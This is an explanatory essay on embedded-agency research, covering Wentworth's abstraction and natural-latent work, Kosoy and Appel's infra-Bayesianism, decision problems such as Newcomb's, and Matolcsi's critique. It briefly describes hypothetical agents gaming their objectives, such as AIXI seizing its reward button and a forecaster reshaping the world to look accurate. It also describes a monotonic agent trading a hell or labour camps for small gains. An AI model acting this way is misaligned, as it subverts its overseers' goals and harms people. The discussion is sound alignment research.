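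Even if all the steps hold, they would show only that solving the lower problems does not solve the higher ones. A solution to a higher problem might still include solutions to the lower ones. The wording of the last rung suggests this, because an agent that reliably did what gets us what we want would have to model the world well enough, choose well and have the right goal. But Demski and Garrabrant define subsystem alignment more narrowly, requiring only that an agent's parts do not work against the whole. On that definition, we can assume any three of the problems are solved and test whether the fourth remains.

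Decision theory poses a problem even when the other three subproblems are absent. The agent in the five-and-ten problem has a clear goal, a complete model of its world, no successor and no parts with goals of their own. The problem of embedded world-models also arises without the other three. A learner who wrongly believes that a fair coin must be biased swings between two false beliefs forever, even though it has no actions to compare, no goals to hand on and no parts with goals of their own. MIRI adds that even the right theory of counterfactuals would not guarantee that a Bayesian agent learns to act well, unless the true world is among its hypotheses.

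Robust delegation is less clearly distinct, because solving the other three subproblems would remove much of it. Right counterfactuals would remove causal Goodhart, aligned subsystems would remove the adversaries that an agent's own searches produce, and a Bayesian with a trustworthy prior could handle much of the rest. The problem of specifying the goal would remain, because a prior about what people want has to come from somewhere. MIRI doubts that any prior could reliably expose flaws in plans that an agent has optimized to look good under that same prior. The problem of trusting successors may also remain, although the form that depends on Löb's theorem may not. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results in which agents that reason with probabilities keep their properties over time.

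Solving delegation would solve part of subsystem alignment. MIRI concedes in its post on subsystem alignment that an agent that could delegate its goals robustly and avoid misalignment by design could probably manage the subsystems it creates on purpose. The programs it finds by searching would still be a problem, but only as long as nobody can understand their code. Anyone who understood the code of the program that prints ones could check whether it ever prints a 0.

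## The case that the difficulty is abstraction

A programmer who understands a program has a description of it that is shorter than a list of every step it takes, but still good enough to predict what it will do. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that finding such descriptions is the main difficulty in embedded agency. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), he claimed that the problems of embedded agents "mostly reduce to problems of abstraction". He expected that solving abstraction would probably lead to solutions to embedded agency. He offered this as an intuition and did not try to prove it.

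### Throwing information away

Abstraction, in Wentworth's sense, means throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to make reliable predictions about some aspects of it. A full description of a gas gives the position and velocity of every molecule, which takes six numbers per molecule. A physicist who keeps only the number of molecules, their average energy and the volume of the box can still predict the pressure. For the simplest kind of gas, the rule is:

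$$\text{pressure}=\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{\text{number of molecules}\times\text{average energy}}{\text{volume}}$$

Doubling the average energy doubles the pressure, whatever the individual molecules are doing.

A street map of New York leaves out potholes, power lines and the width of the streets. It still works for measuring the distance between two places, but it is useless to someone who wants to dig without hitting a water main. An abstraction is good or bad only relative to a set of questions, and most of Wentworth's open problems are about that relation. They include which questions a given map can be used to answer, which territories can have a map much smaller than themselves, and how a construction crew should combine a street map with a map of the water mains.

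### The four headings as problems about maps

Embedded world-models fit this scheme best. An agent smaller than its world has to leave something out, unless the world is so repetitive that a short description captures all of it. Ontological crises and models at several levels of detail both raise questions about how one model relates to another.

The problem is harder when the territory reacts to the map. Suppose 100 drivers choose between two roads, each of which takes 10 minutes plus a tenth of a minute for every driver on it. A navigation company sees that road A is empty and sends everyone there. Road A now takes 20 minutes and road B takes 10, so the advice is wrong because people followed it. If the company picks a road at random for each driver, about 50 end up on each, both roads take about 15 minutes, and a forecast of 15 minutes is correct. Wentworth concludes that a map of a world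 containing the map needs some randomness, as a player does in a game where being predictable is a disadvantage. He admits that he has not said what the mapmaker is trying to maximize in this game, and expects the answer to come from a theory of ordinary maps.

A reader of the post pointed out another obstacle. Game theorists study how to replace a large game with a smaller one, and they typically find that computing a near-optimal simplification takes at least as much computation as solving the full game. An embedded agent doesn't have that much computing power, so a useful theory has to explain how to build decent simplified models with much less computation.

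In decision theory, Wentworth starts from the premise that an agent evaluates counterfactuals on its map of the world, not on the world itself. He infers that the map must be causal, meaning it records what depends on what, so that the agent can change one part and trace the effects. Changes on the map must also correspond to changes in the world, and the agent must know which parts of the map represent its own computations.

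An agent with such a map could solve the five-and-ten problem by setting its action to "take the $10" and reading off the result, without proving anything about which bill it will actually take.

But this solution doesn't use abstraction in the sense of discarding information. The agent already has a complete model, and lacks only a rule for which part of it to change and what else should change along with it. Wentworth includes part of that rule in his requirements for a theory of abstraction, which stretches the word, but he leaves out the hardest part, which is how an agent should handle copies of itself. He says that is a question for decision theory, to take up after abstraction. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, whether the agent cooperates depends on the answer.

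Robust delegation becomes the problem of mapping the map-making process, because an agent that wants to improve its own thinking has to model how it produces its maps. Its goals refer to things on the old map, so it has to ask whether those things can be translated to the new map and whether they ever matched anything in the world. Wentworth calls this "hard mode" and would postpone it until there is a theory of simpler maps. He excludes some kinds of self-improvement from the reduction, such as rewriting code to run faster or changing one's own decision theory. He suspects the excluded problems are usually easier.

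The 2019 post does not deal with Goodhart's law, but Wentworth came back to it in *The Plan* (2023), one of his yearly accounts of his research. He argues that a proxy can safely be approximate as long as it is approximately right everywhere. Suppose the proxy never differs from the true goal by more than ε. Let *a* be the action with the best proxy score and *b* the action that is really best. Then:

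$$\text{goal}(a)\;\ge\;\text{proxy}(a)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\text{proxy}(b)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;\text{goal}(b)-2\varepsilon$$

If ε is 0.01, the agent loses at most 0.02 by following the proxy, however hard it optimizes. A quantilizer needs only a small average error, but it has to limit its optimization.

Wentworth hopes that a precise enough concept will yield a proxy with no bad region. His example is a device that leaks radio signals. If its designers only ensure that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside, an adversary may still learn something from it. For instance, a signal that is −1, 0 or 1 with equal odds has zero correlation with its own square, yet anyone who sees the square knows whether the signal was 0. If the designers instead make the mutual information zero, so that seeing the leak does not change the odds of any internal signal, no analysis of the leak will help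 an adversary. The example shows that a concept can remain reliable under heavy optimization, but nobody has a comparable definition of what people want.

For subsystem alignment, Wentworth says that an agent can't treat itself as a black box, because it has to recognize any parts of itself that are mapmakers with their own goals. He wants an algorithm that can do this, and notes that an AI would need the same ability to identify the humans in its world and learn their values. Such an algorithm would help someone who can't read a program and can now only run it and watch what it does. It wouldn't settle whether the objective it found was harmful, or what to do about it.

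### Prerequisite or reduction

A strict reduction would show how to turn a finished theory of abstraction into a theory of decisions, and likewise for the other subproblems. Wentworth mostly argues for the weaker claim that nobody can state the other problems properly without a theory of abstraction, which he calls a "prerequisite" on the "critical path".

*The Plan* also reads more like an order of study. One of its examples is the tiling agent, which copies itself as a bacterium does. Wentworth would like a test that could find anything that reliably copies itself in a simulation of low-level physics. He guesses that 80% of the problem is saying what counts as a copy, since no two bacteria match atom for atom. Yet he puts tiling agents on a list of problems to tackle after a hoped-for "grand theorem" about abstraction.

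He treats corrigibility, the design of AI systems that accept correction, similarly. He thinks the full problem for embedded agents probably requires understanding abstraction, but he suggests that other people could already work on one piece, finding a goal structure that gets around MIRI's impossibility results. If solving abstraction were enough to solve delegation, neither of these would be a separate project.

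### Demski's objections

Demski replied in the comments that leaving self-reference until later would be risky. Part of a map's value comes from what people do after reading it, so a mapmaker has to watch for catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecies. Self-reference also makes it harder to say what makes a belief good. A forecaster judged only on accuracy could improve its record by making the world easier to predict, much as AIXI could get more reward by seizing its reward button.

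He worried more that self-reference may change what kind of thing a belief is. Ordinarily, a probability of one half expresses ignorance. In the traffic example, it arises because the company can't predict that everyone will do best on road A without making the prediction false. Demski suspected that these two kinds of probability may be fundamentally different, in which case a theory developed without self-reference might describe the wrong kind.

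Wentworth was more confident that the answer would look like probability under some new interpretation. He thought throwing away information would be the key to it, and gave an example with dice. Somebody rolls a 3 and a 5 and wants to forget the total while remembering as much as possible about the roll. Remembering only the difference between the dice doesn't work, because a difference of 5 would reveal that the roll was a 1 and a 6, which total 7.

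A reader found a method that does work. For every total other than 8, you randomly pick one roll with that total. You then add the real roll and remember only the resulting list of eleven. The list rules out 25 of the 36 possible rolls without changing the odds of any total. The picks must be random because in a standard list the one unusual entry would be the real roll. So randomness enters someone's beliefs here without any self-reference. This gives Wentworth's hunch some support, but dice don't react to what anyone believes about them, so the example doesn't settle Demski's worry.

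Wentworth and Demski argued longest about time. Wentworth pictured an agent as one small piece of a vast circuit, which takes in information, does some calculation, and outputs a single decision. Demski preferred to picture a flow through a fluid. An agent that can't work out everything that follows from what it knows may get any particular decision wrong, on almost any definition of "wrong", so he argued that the most one can ask is that it tends to improve over time, provided nothing kills it first. He also doubted that one-shot agents occur, except by freak accident, because anything that behaves like an agent probably has a learning process somewhere in its past.

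Demski therefore considers robust delegation central, though he agrees that it is hard. He sees an existential catastrophe caused by AI as a failure of delegation more than of decision theory or world-modelling, but he allowed that the case for blaming subsystem alignment is similarly strong. Even updateless decision theory interests him largely because it keeps an agent's choices consistent over time. On this view, Wentworth would be postponing the central problem.

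Wentworth agreed that a full theory must cover agents that keep learning, and that delegation is a central part of the problem, but he expected no significant progress on it until someone understood one-shot agents. He used cats as an example. Explaining how cats came to behave as they do requires evolution, but people could see that cats pursue goals, and roughly what they want and can learn, long before anyone had heard of evolution. A cat learns a little, never comes close to optimal behaviour and eventually dies, but a theory of agency should still apply to it. He similarly argued that one has to say what mesa-optimizers are before asking which searches produce them.

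Demski thought the cat example showed less than this. Cats don't get everything right on the first try, and Wentworth himself had compared a single-celled organism to gradient descent, which improves by small steps, rather than to an expected utility maximizer. Demski also argued that researchers had studied one-shot decisions far more, so the easier discoveries were probably in the neglected direction. But he conceded that theories of long-run learning tend to avoid finite problems, and he encouraged Wentworth to continue if he was making progress.

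The cat example does show that people can recognize an agent without knowing its history, but not that anyone can say what a limited agent ought to do in a single decision, which Demski doubts. Recognition would help most with subsystem alignment, while decision theory needs a standard for good choices, so each of them may be right about a different subproblem.

### Natural latents as a test

If Wentworth is right, progress on abstraction should bring progress on embedded agency. His later work is about natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different minds would arrive at in the same environment. *Natural Abstractions* (2023) formally proved several of his early results and criticized the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

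The main result since then comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, as a physicist might use temperature to explain the motions of molecules. Take two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

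$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

The first condition is that, for someone who knows Λ, neither part gives any further information about the other. The second is that either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. One chunk of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and for someone who knows the temperature, the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

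Suppose Alice's model has a natural latent Λ, and Bob makes the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explains them with a different latent that meets only the first condition. Bob's latent then fixes the value of Alice's. When Bob's latent is held at one value, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But those two always agree, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Λ has a single value for each value of Bob's latent.

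No weaker conditions would give Alice this guarantee. Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since each trivially meets the first condition. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if her latent can be worked out from each part alone.

The theorem also allows for small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and does the same for another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, so knowing one answer leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the other, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Carol's first answer.

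Of the problems of embedded agency, the theorem about natural latents bears most directly on ontological crises. If a concept in an old theory is a natural latent, it can still be expressed in any new theory that makes the same predictions about the two parts and fully explains how they are connected. An agent with a goal about temperature could therefore keep that goal through a revolution in physics. The agent that makes diamonds would need "diamond" to be a natural latent, and natural latents do not always exist. Even when one does, the theorem guarantees that a translation is possible but does not provide a way to find it.

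The foundations took longer than Wentworth and Lorell expected. Many plausible concepts meet only a looser version of the second condition. In a bathroom, the temperature affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who has seen the mirror may learn almost nothing more about the temperature from checking for goose pimples, but still not know the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a latent meets the looser version, there is also one that meets the strict version with a comparable error. In the bathroom, the strict latent would be roughly whether the room is warm enough for the mirror to fog.

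They announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found a flaw, and *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) describes cases in which the error of the faulty step has no upper limit. In August 2026 Lorell proved the conjecture with the help of language models and Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. He showed that the total error of the strict latent is at most 1,771 times that of the loose one, and readers have since cut that factor to 96. For a loose latent with an error of 0.01 bits, the limit on the strict latent's error has therefore fallen from 17.71 bits to 0.96. Numerical experiments suggest that the true factor is about 2.

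In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth writes that natural latents are arguably the only rigorous foothold so far on the core problem of abstraction, and that he and Lorell do not know what the next one will look like. Natural latents may identify which quantities belong in a high-level law, but they reveal little about the law itself. Someone using the theory might learn that energy, volume and the number of molecules matter in a gas, but not that doubling the energy doubles the pressure. The theory therefore does not yet cover even the example Wentworth used to introduce abstraction. The results he lists also do not explain self-referential maps, an agent's counterfactuals about its own actions, or how to recognize an agent.

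This is only weak evidence against the 2019 claim, which was about a finished theory, and few people are working on one. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

Sam Eisenstat has developed a second theory with similar aims. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it with the example of a clerk who answers visitors' questions from a set of notebooks and tries to fetch as little text as possible. Suppose fluid mechanics needs 30 pages of its own, population dynamics needs 20, and both need the same 10 pages on differential equations. If each notebook has its own copy of the shared pages, the clerk must fetch 70 pages for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Putting the shared pages in a separate notebook reduces this to 60. Eisenstat proved that any two people who organize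 their information nearly as well as possible in this sense will end up with concepts they can approximately translate into each other's. His theory starts from the questions someone needs to answer, as Wentworth's 2019 definition of abstraction did, and it allows for layers of concepts, whereas a natural latent is a single variable.

Two separate approaches lead to similar theorems, which is encouraging for Wentworth. But some readers of his 2025 update doubt that there is one theory to find. One argued that good concepts, like a strong economy, depend on many separate ideas and have no single formula. Another thought that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind that has them, so an AI might not find them natural. If the first reader is right, tracing the four subproblems back to abstraction would not make them one problem, because abstraction would itself be many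 separate problems.

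## The case that the difficulty is a world outside the agent's hypotheses

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that several problems of embedded agency all arise because the true world is not among the hypotheses an agent can consider. She is concerned with what an agent has to leave out of its map, while Wentworth asks what it can safely leave out. With Alexander Appel, she developed infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how to learn and act under this limitation. If she is right, the theory should lead to progress on more than one of the four subproblems.

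### Why an agent does not fit among its own hypotheses

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on his podcast AXRP, Kosoy based her argument on computation. A learning agent has to calculate with all of its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent does. None of them can therefore include the agent, or a world that contains it. Self-prediction also leads to a paradox, because if somebody told you what you were about to do, you could do the opposite.

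In Kosoy's view, it follows that an agent trying to improve itself must reason about itself with an imperfect model. It also follows that an agent whose world contains a perfect predictor of its choices can't predict the predictor, since it could then work out its own next move and do something else. When Filan summed up infra-Bayesianism as a way to handle both worlds the agent can't describe and predictors, Kosoy replied that the second is "a special case of the first". She also said that logical uncertainty is in some sense the same problem in different words.

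This last claim is consistent with the blueprint example, because Kosoy counts something as a hypothesis only if the agent can calculate with it. The reasoner in that example has a correct blueprint but no time to work through it, so the blueprint is not a hypothesis in Kosoy's sense.

The popular version of the argument is that an agent can't fit inside its own head. Some readers objected that a program can contain a complete description of its own code by quining, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem does. Her stricter definition also answers this objection, because a prediction requires the code's output, and an agent can have its own code without knowing what it will output.

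A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a 2025 restatement of the argument, asked whether a learner needs to be able to compute its hypotheses. The reader imagined a learner trying to find out which of two functions it has been given. Both take a network of points. The first returns the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and the second returns the size of the largest group with no joins. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but the learner can tell them apart by testing a network of 20 points that are all joined, because the first function returns 20 and the second returns 1. Someone replied that the example works but that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the real universe. That seems right, but it makes the need for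 computable hypotheses a claim about practical learners rather than a theorem about all learners.

### Hypotheses with gaps in them

Suppose every even-numbered bit in an endless sequence is 0, and the agent has no good hypothesis about the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for the whole sequence, including the odd bits. In a second interview, Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy pointed out that bad guesses about the odd bits can also spoil what the agent learns about the even ones.

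For example, suppose the even bits are all 0, the odd bits are all 1, and a Bayesian agent starts with equal odds on two hypotheses. Under the first, even bits are always 0 and odd bits are 1 a tenth of the time. Under the second, even bits are fair coin flips and odd bits are 1 nine-tenths of the time. The first hypothesis gives each pair of bits a probability of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and the second gives it 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so every pair multiplies the odds by 4.5 in favour of the second. After ten pairs the odds are about 3.4 million to 1, and the agent is almost certain that the next even bit is a coin flip, although every even bit so far has been 0.

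An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. Here the set contains every distribution in which the even bits are certain to be 0, whatever probabilities it gives the odd bits. The set must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. For a single event, a convex set amounts to a range of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

The agent may have several of these hypotheses, and it scores a policy, which is a complete plan for what to do after every possible observation, as follows:

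$$V(\pi)=\sum_i w_i\;\min_{p\in H_i}\;E_{p,\pi}[U]$$

Here π is the policy, $w_i$ is the weight the agent gives hypothesis $H_i$, and $E_{p,\pi}[U]$ is the expected utility of following π if the distribution *p* is correct. The agent picks the policy with the highest score. It plans for the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages across hypotheses, as a Bayesian would.

Suppose the agent may bet $1 at even odds on each bit, or decline, and its only hypothesis is the set above. It bets on 0 for every even bit, because that bet wins under every distribution in the set. It declines to bet on odd bits, because whichever way it bets, some distribution in the set makes the bet a sure loss. It earns $1 for every two bits, whatever the odd bits are. In general, if the true world is anywhere in the set, the agent can expect at least the worst-case value. Averaging the set into one distribution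 would remove this guarantee, because the average is an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis that assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows how an adversary could exploit the difference. Omega, a very good predictor, picks one of two yes-or-no questions to ask, each equally likely to have either answer. A player wins $1.10 for a correct answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may refuse to play. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that his bets don't influence the answers, so he values each bet at 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1 = 5 cents and plays. But Omega can ask him a question he will get wrong unless he would be right about both, which happens only a quarter of the time. He therefore averages 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, makes no assumption about how Omega chooses. Her set of hypotheses includes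 a distribution in which Omega always chooses badly for her, so she refuses to play and loses nothing.

Planning for the worst case is useful only if the hypothesis rules out some worlds. If it included every possible world, every plan would end in disaster in at least one of them, and the agent would have no reason to prefer one plan to another.

### Updates that keep to the plan

An infra-Bayesian agent also needs a new way to learn from evidence, because the obvious rule can lead it to abandon a plan that was right when the agent made it. Under that rule, the agent updates every distribution in the set separately and then plans for the worst of the results. Diffractor (Appel's online name) and Vanessa illustrate the problem with a coin in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

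The agent sees a fair coin land and then has to say "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two sets of rules applies, and gives them no probabilities. Under COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. Under REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whatever it says when the coin lands tails, but when the coin lands heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". It should clearly say "tails" when the coin lands tails, since this helps under COPY and costs nothing under REVERSE HEADS. The table shows the expected reward over both sides of the coin for each thing it might say when the coin lands heads:

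| Reply when the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the flip, the best plan is therefore to say "tails" whatever happens. Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the agent forgets about the tails branch, each reply gets 1 under one set of rules and 0 under the other, so the worst cases are equal and the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. To keep to it, the agent must remember that the tails branch was worth 0.5 under COPY and 0.25 under REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts to what it can still win gives the same table as before.

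The theory therefore attaches two numbers to each distribution. One is the probability the distribution gave to the observations so far, and the other is the utility the agent expected in the branches that did not happen. The second number depends on what the agent would have done in those branches, so an infra-Bayesian update depends on the agent's goals and plans as well as the evidence. Kosoy told Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described an equivalent rule using different mathematics.

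### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard test of how an agent should treat a predictor. The agent can take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B, which the agent can't see into, contains $1,000,000 if the predictor, Omega, predicted that the agent would take only box B, and nothing if Omega predicted that it would take both. Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed. But if Omega is always right, an agent that takes both gets $1,000 and an agent that takes only box B gets $1,000,000.

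The infra-Bayesian agent can't predict Omega, so its hypothesis is a set that allows Omega to predict either choice. Planning for the worst then gives the wrong answer, because the agent worries that it might take only box B and find it empty. Kosoy and Appel therefore added a device that they call the Nirvana trick. If the agent ever does something that Omega did not predict, the hypothesis sends it to an imaginary state of infinite utility. Such a state can never be the worst case, so mispredictions drop out of the calculation:

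| Choice | Omega predicted box B only | Omega predicted both boxes | Worst case | Worst case with Nirvana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 (mispredicted) | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 (mispredicted) | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

With Nirvana, the agent takes only box B. No observation can contradict the imaginary state, because the agent never sees Omega make a mistake.

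Some readers thought this was a trick. One asked why the theory adds impossible cases with infinite value only to ignore them, when it could just cross them out. In that reader's view, the theory only returns the answer its designers put in. Kosoy replied that later versions of the theory don't need Nirvana, because they represent a misprediction as a contradiction. In *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, some probability goes missing whenever the agent departs from Omega's prediction, and missing probability adds nothing to the agent's losses. She argued that the more important point is about learning. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards by trial and error, comes to take only box B if it plays Newcomb's problem many times, but it fails to learn the best policy in some other games with predictors. An infra-Bayesian learner provably learns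 the best policy in a wide class of such games.

In counterfactual mugging, for instance, Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth ($1,000,000 − $100)/2 = $499,950 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, causal decision theory recommends refusing, and so does evidential decision theory, which judges a choice by what it is evidence for. The infra-Bayesian agent pays because its update rule still takes the tails branch into account.

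Evidential and causal decision theory recommend different actions in XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cost its owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or if there are termites and the owner will refuse. An owner who pays such letters loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and one who refuses loses $10,000. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment is good evidence that the house has no termites. Causal decision theory and infra-Bayesianism recommend refusing.

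These results answer the charge that infra-Bayesianism is just evidential decision theory, although the two agree about Newcomb's problem. They don't fully answer the charge that the designers put the solution in by hand. The guarantee applies only if the agent already has a hypothesis under which Omega's predictions never fail, and the rule for mispredictions does not follow from gaps in the agent's hypotheses.

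### A predictor that nobody can catch out

The method fails when both boxes are transparent. Suppose Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to do so, which earns $1,000,000. But the infra-Bayesian agent has to consider an Omega that expects it to take both boxes and therefore leaves box B empty. The agent then never sees a full box B, so it can't prove this Omega wrong. Its worst case is $1,000 whatever it would have done with a full box, so it has no reason to adopt the best policy.

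Kosoy and Appel call the missing condition pseudocausality. Roughly, it requires that what happens to the agent not depend on what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a theorem that whenever this condition holds, the agent's losses in the repeated game approach those of the best policy.

A little noise fixes the transparent case. If Omega fills box B by accident 1% of the time, an agent that responds to a full box B by taking only that box will eventually contradict the false prediction. If Omega makes this prediction every round, the chance that it goes uncontradicted for 500 rounds is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. Over many rounds, the false prediction stops being the worst case, and the agent learns the best policy. Kosoy told Filan that the agent could get the same effect by occasionally acting at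 random, but called this "a little hacky".

She has also argued that success here may be too much to ask. A learner has to drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, but the best policy in the transparent game requires it to keep trusting the hypothesis after such an observation. Her critic expected a good learner to manage this anyway, while she guessed that somebody could prove it impossible. If she is right, no theory of learning could solve all of decision theory as Demski and Garrabrant understand it, because part of it conflicts with learning.

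### Dropping the boundary

The agent described so far is still dualistic, but its world is too complicated for it. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) removes the boundary between agent and environment, which takes considerably more mathematics. This suggests that failed realizability is not the whole difficulty, since a theory built to handle it left out the first item on Demski and Garrabrant's list of complications.

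Kosoy and Appel start from a weakness in AIXI. An agent can't predict what it will see from the laws of physics alone, so each of AIXI's hypotheses needs a bridge rule that translates the state of the world into, say, the pixels of the agent's camera. These rules are long, and describing the world from the camera's point of view also distorts what counts as simple. If somebody threw a towel over the camera and every pixel went black, AIXI would take seriously the idea that the constants of physics change whenever this happens, because "all pixels are black" is a short description. A physicist would dismiss the idea, because it takes a very long description to pick out one towel and one camera from everything else in the universe. AIXI also can't use evolution to explain its own existence, since its hypotheses contain nothing before its first observation.

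A physicalist hypothesis describes the world from no particular point of view. It is a joint belief about physical states and what various programs output. A mathematical operation, the bridge transform, determines which programs the physical world runs. The agent knows its own code, so it can check where that code runs in a hypothetical world and what inputs the code receives there. Those inputs are what the agent should expect to observe if the hypothesis is true.

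The same operation gives the agent its counterfactuals. To evaluate a policy, the agent keeps only those combinations of physics and program outputs in which its own program behaves as the policy requires. It applies this requirement only to histories that the world actually runs through its code, so the requirement doesn't cover copies of the agent with false memories. Kosoy and Appel add this restriction because an agent that can't trust its memory can't learn.

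The agent's goals are also about computations rather than physical objects, so a new theory of physics doesn't make them meaningless. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics its designers used to define "diamond". This directly answers the problem of ontological crises, but it requires accepting that nothing matters except which computations the world runs.

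### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who trained in pure mathematics and studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for more than three months, published a critical assessment of it in 2023. He agreed that it handles Newcomb-like problems well and that its physicalist version dissolves the five-and-ten problem. He also thought infra-Bayesianism improved on classical learning theory for worlds outside the agent's hypotheses. But he found many definitions and conjectures and very few theorems about what infra-Bayesian agents can do that AIXI can't. He stressed that the questions of embedded agency are diverse and that Kosoy had never claimed one theory could answer them all.

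Kosoy and Matolcsi disagree about how detailed a hypothesis has to be. Kosoy's case depends on the agent being able to describe a few regularities and leave the rest of the world open. Matolcsi suspected that useful hypotheses would still need an unfeasible amount of detail. Somebody driving to work, for example, has to rely on the bridge, the brakes and the other drivers, and must rule out a disaster from each of them before the worst case is good enough to act on. The agent that bets on bits avoids this problem because it can decline to bet on those it doesn't understand. There is no general estimate of how much an agent must know before the theory's guarantees become useful.

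Matolcsi also pointed out that the theory doesn't address traps, which are actions that cause irreversible harm. An agent can't learn which actions are fatal by trying them, and if it avoids every action that might be fatal, it may never do anything. Kosoy treats traps as a separate question and told Filan that guarantees in learning theory usually assume the agent can recover from its mistakes. Real agents can't assume this. Even an agent whose hypotheses included the true world would face this problem if it couldn't safely find out which hypothesis was true.

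Matolcsi's most serious objection was to the monotonicity principle. The mathematics of the physicalist theory doesn't allow the agent to give any computation a negative value, so it can regard torture as worthless but not as worse than nothing. It would create a hell in return for an ice cream. Kosoy acknowledged the problem and tentatively suggested that resources in the universe are probably finite, so an agent that builds a hell gives up the chance to build something good in the same space. Matolcsi replied that such an agent would still have no objection to putting people in labour camps if this helped it spread through space a little faster. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity*, he argued that ordinary infra-Bayesianism also leads to the principle, given a fairly natural assumption.

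Later work addresses some of these complaints. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) develops the physicalist theory without the monotonicity principle, so the principle is not essential to thinking of the world in terms of computations. A 2024 study of bandits (simple repeated gambles) and an April 2025 paper on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory work on learning guarantees.

### From world-models to delegation and subsystems

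Kosoy's argument applies to embedded world-models almost by definition, and also to much of decision theory. A theory of how to act in a world the agent can't describe helps with problems that involve predictors, such as Newcomb's problem. The reverse doesn't hold, because solving Newcomb's problem would not tell an agent how to learn about a sequence of bits it only partly understands.

Robust delegation is harder to fit under this difficulty. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* mentions it among the problems of agents that change themselves, because no agent has a perfect model of itself. This explains why a parent agent can't predict a more capable successor, which Soares and Fallenstein had already argued, but it doesn't give the parent a reason to trust one.

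The theory does offer two things a solution could use. The first is its update rule, which ensures that an agent's later self keeps following the plan its earlier self thought best. This is a modest kind of delegation, in which the successor has the same goal and reasons the same way. The second is the hypothesis with gaps, which would let a parent describe its successor by one property, such as never spending more than its budget, and leave everything else open. The parent's worst case would then cover every successor with that property, including ones far cleverer than the parent. But the parent would still need grounds for believing that its successor has the property, and Löb's theorem makes those grounds difficult to establish.

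None of this supplies the goal, because the infra-Bayesian formula takes the utility *U* as given, just as AIXI's takes the rewards as given. If *U* is a bad proxy for the intended goal, an agent that plans for the worst case will protect the proxy. The monotonicity principle made this problem worse, because people who consider suffering worse than nothing could not have given a physicalist agent that view.

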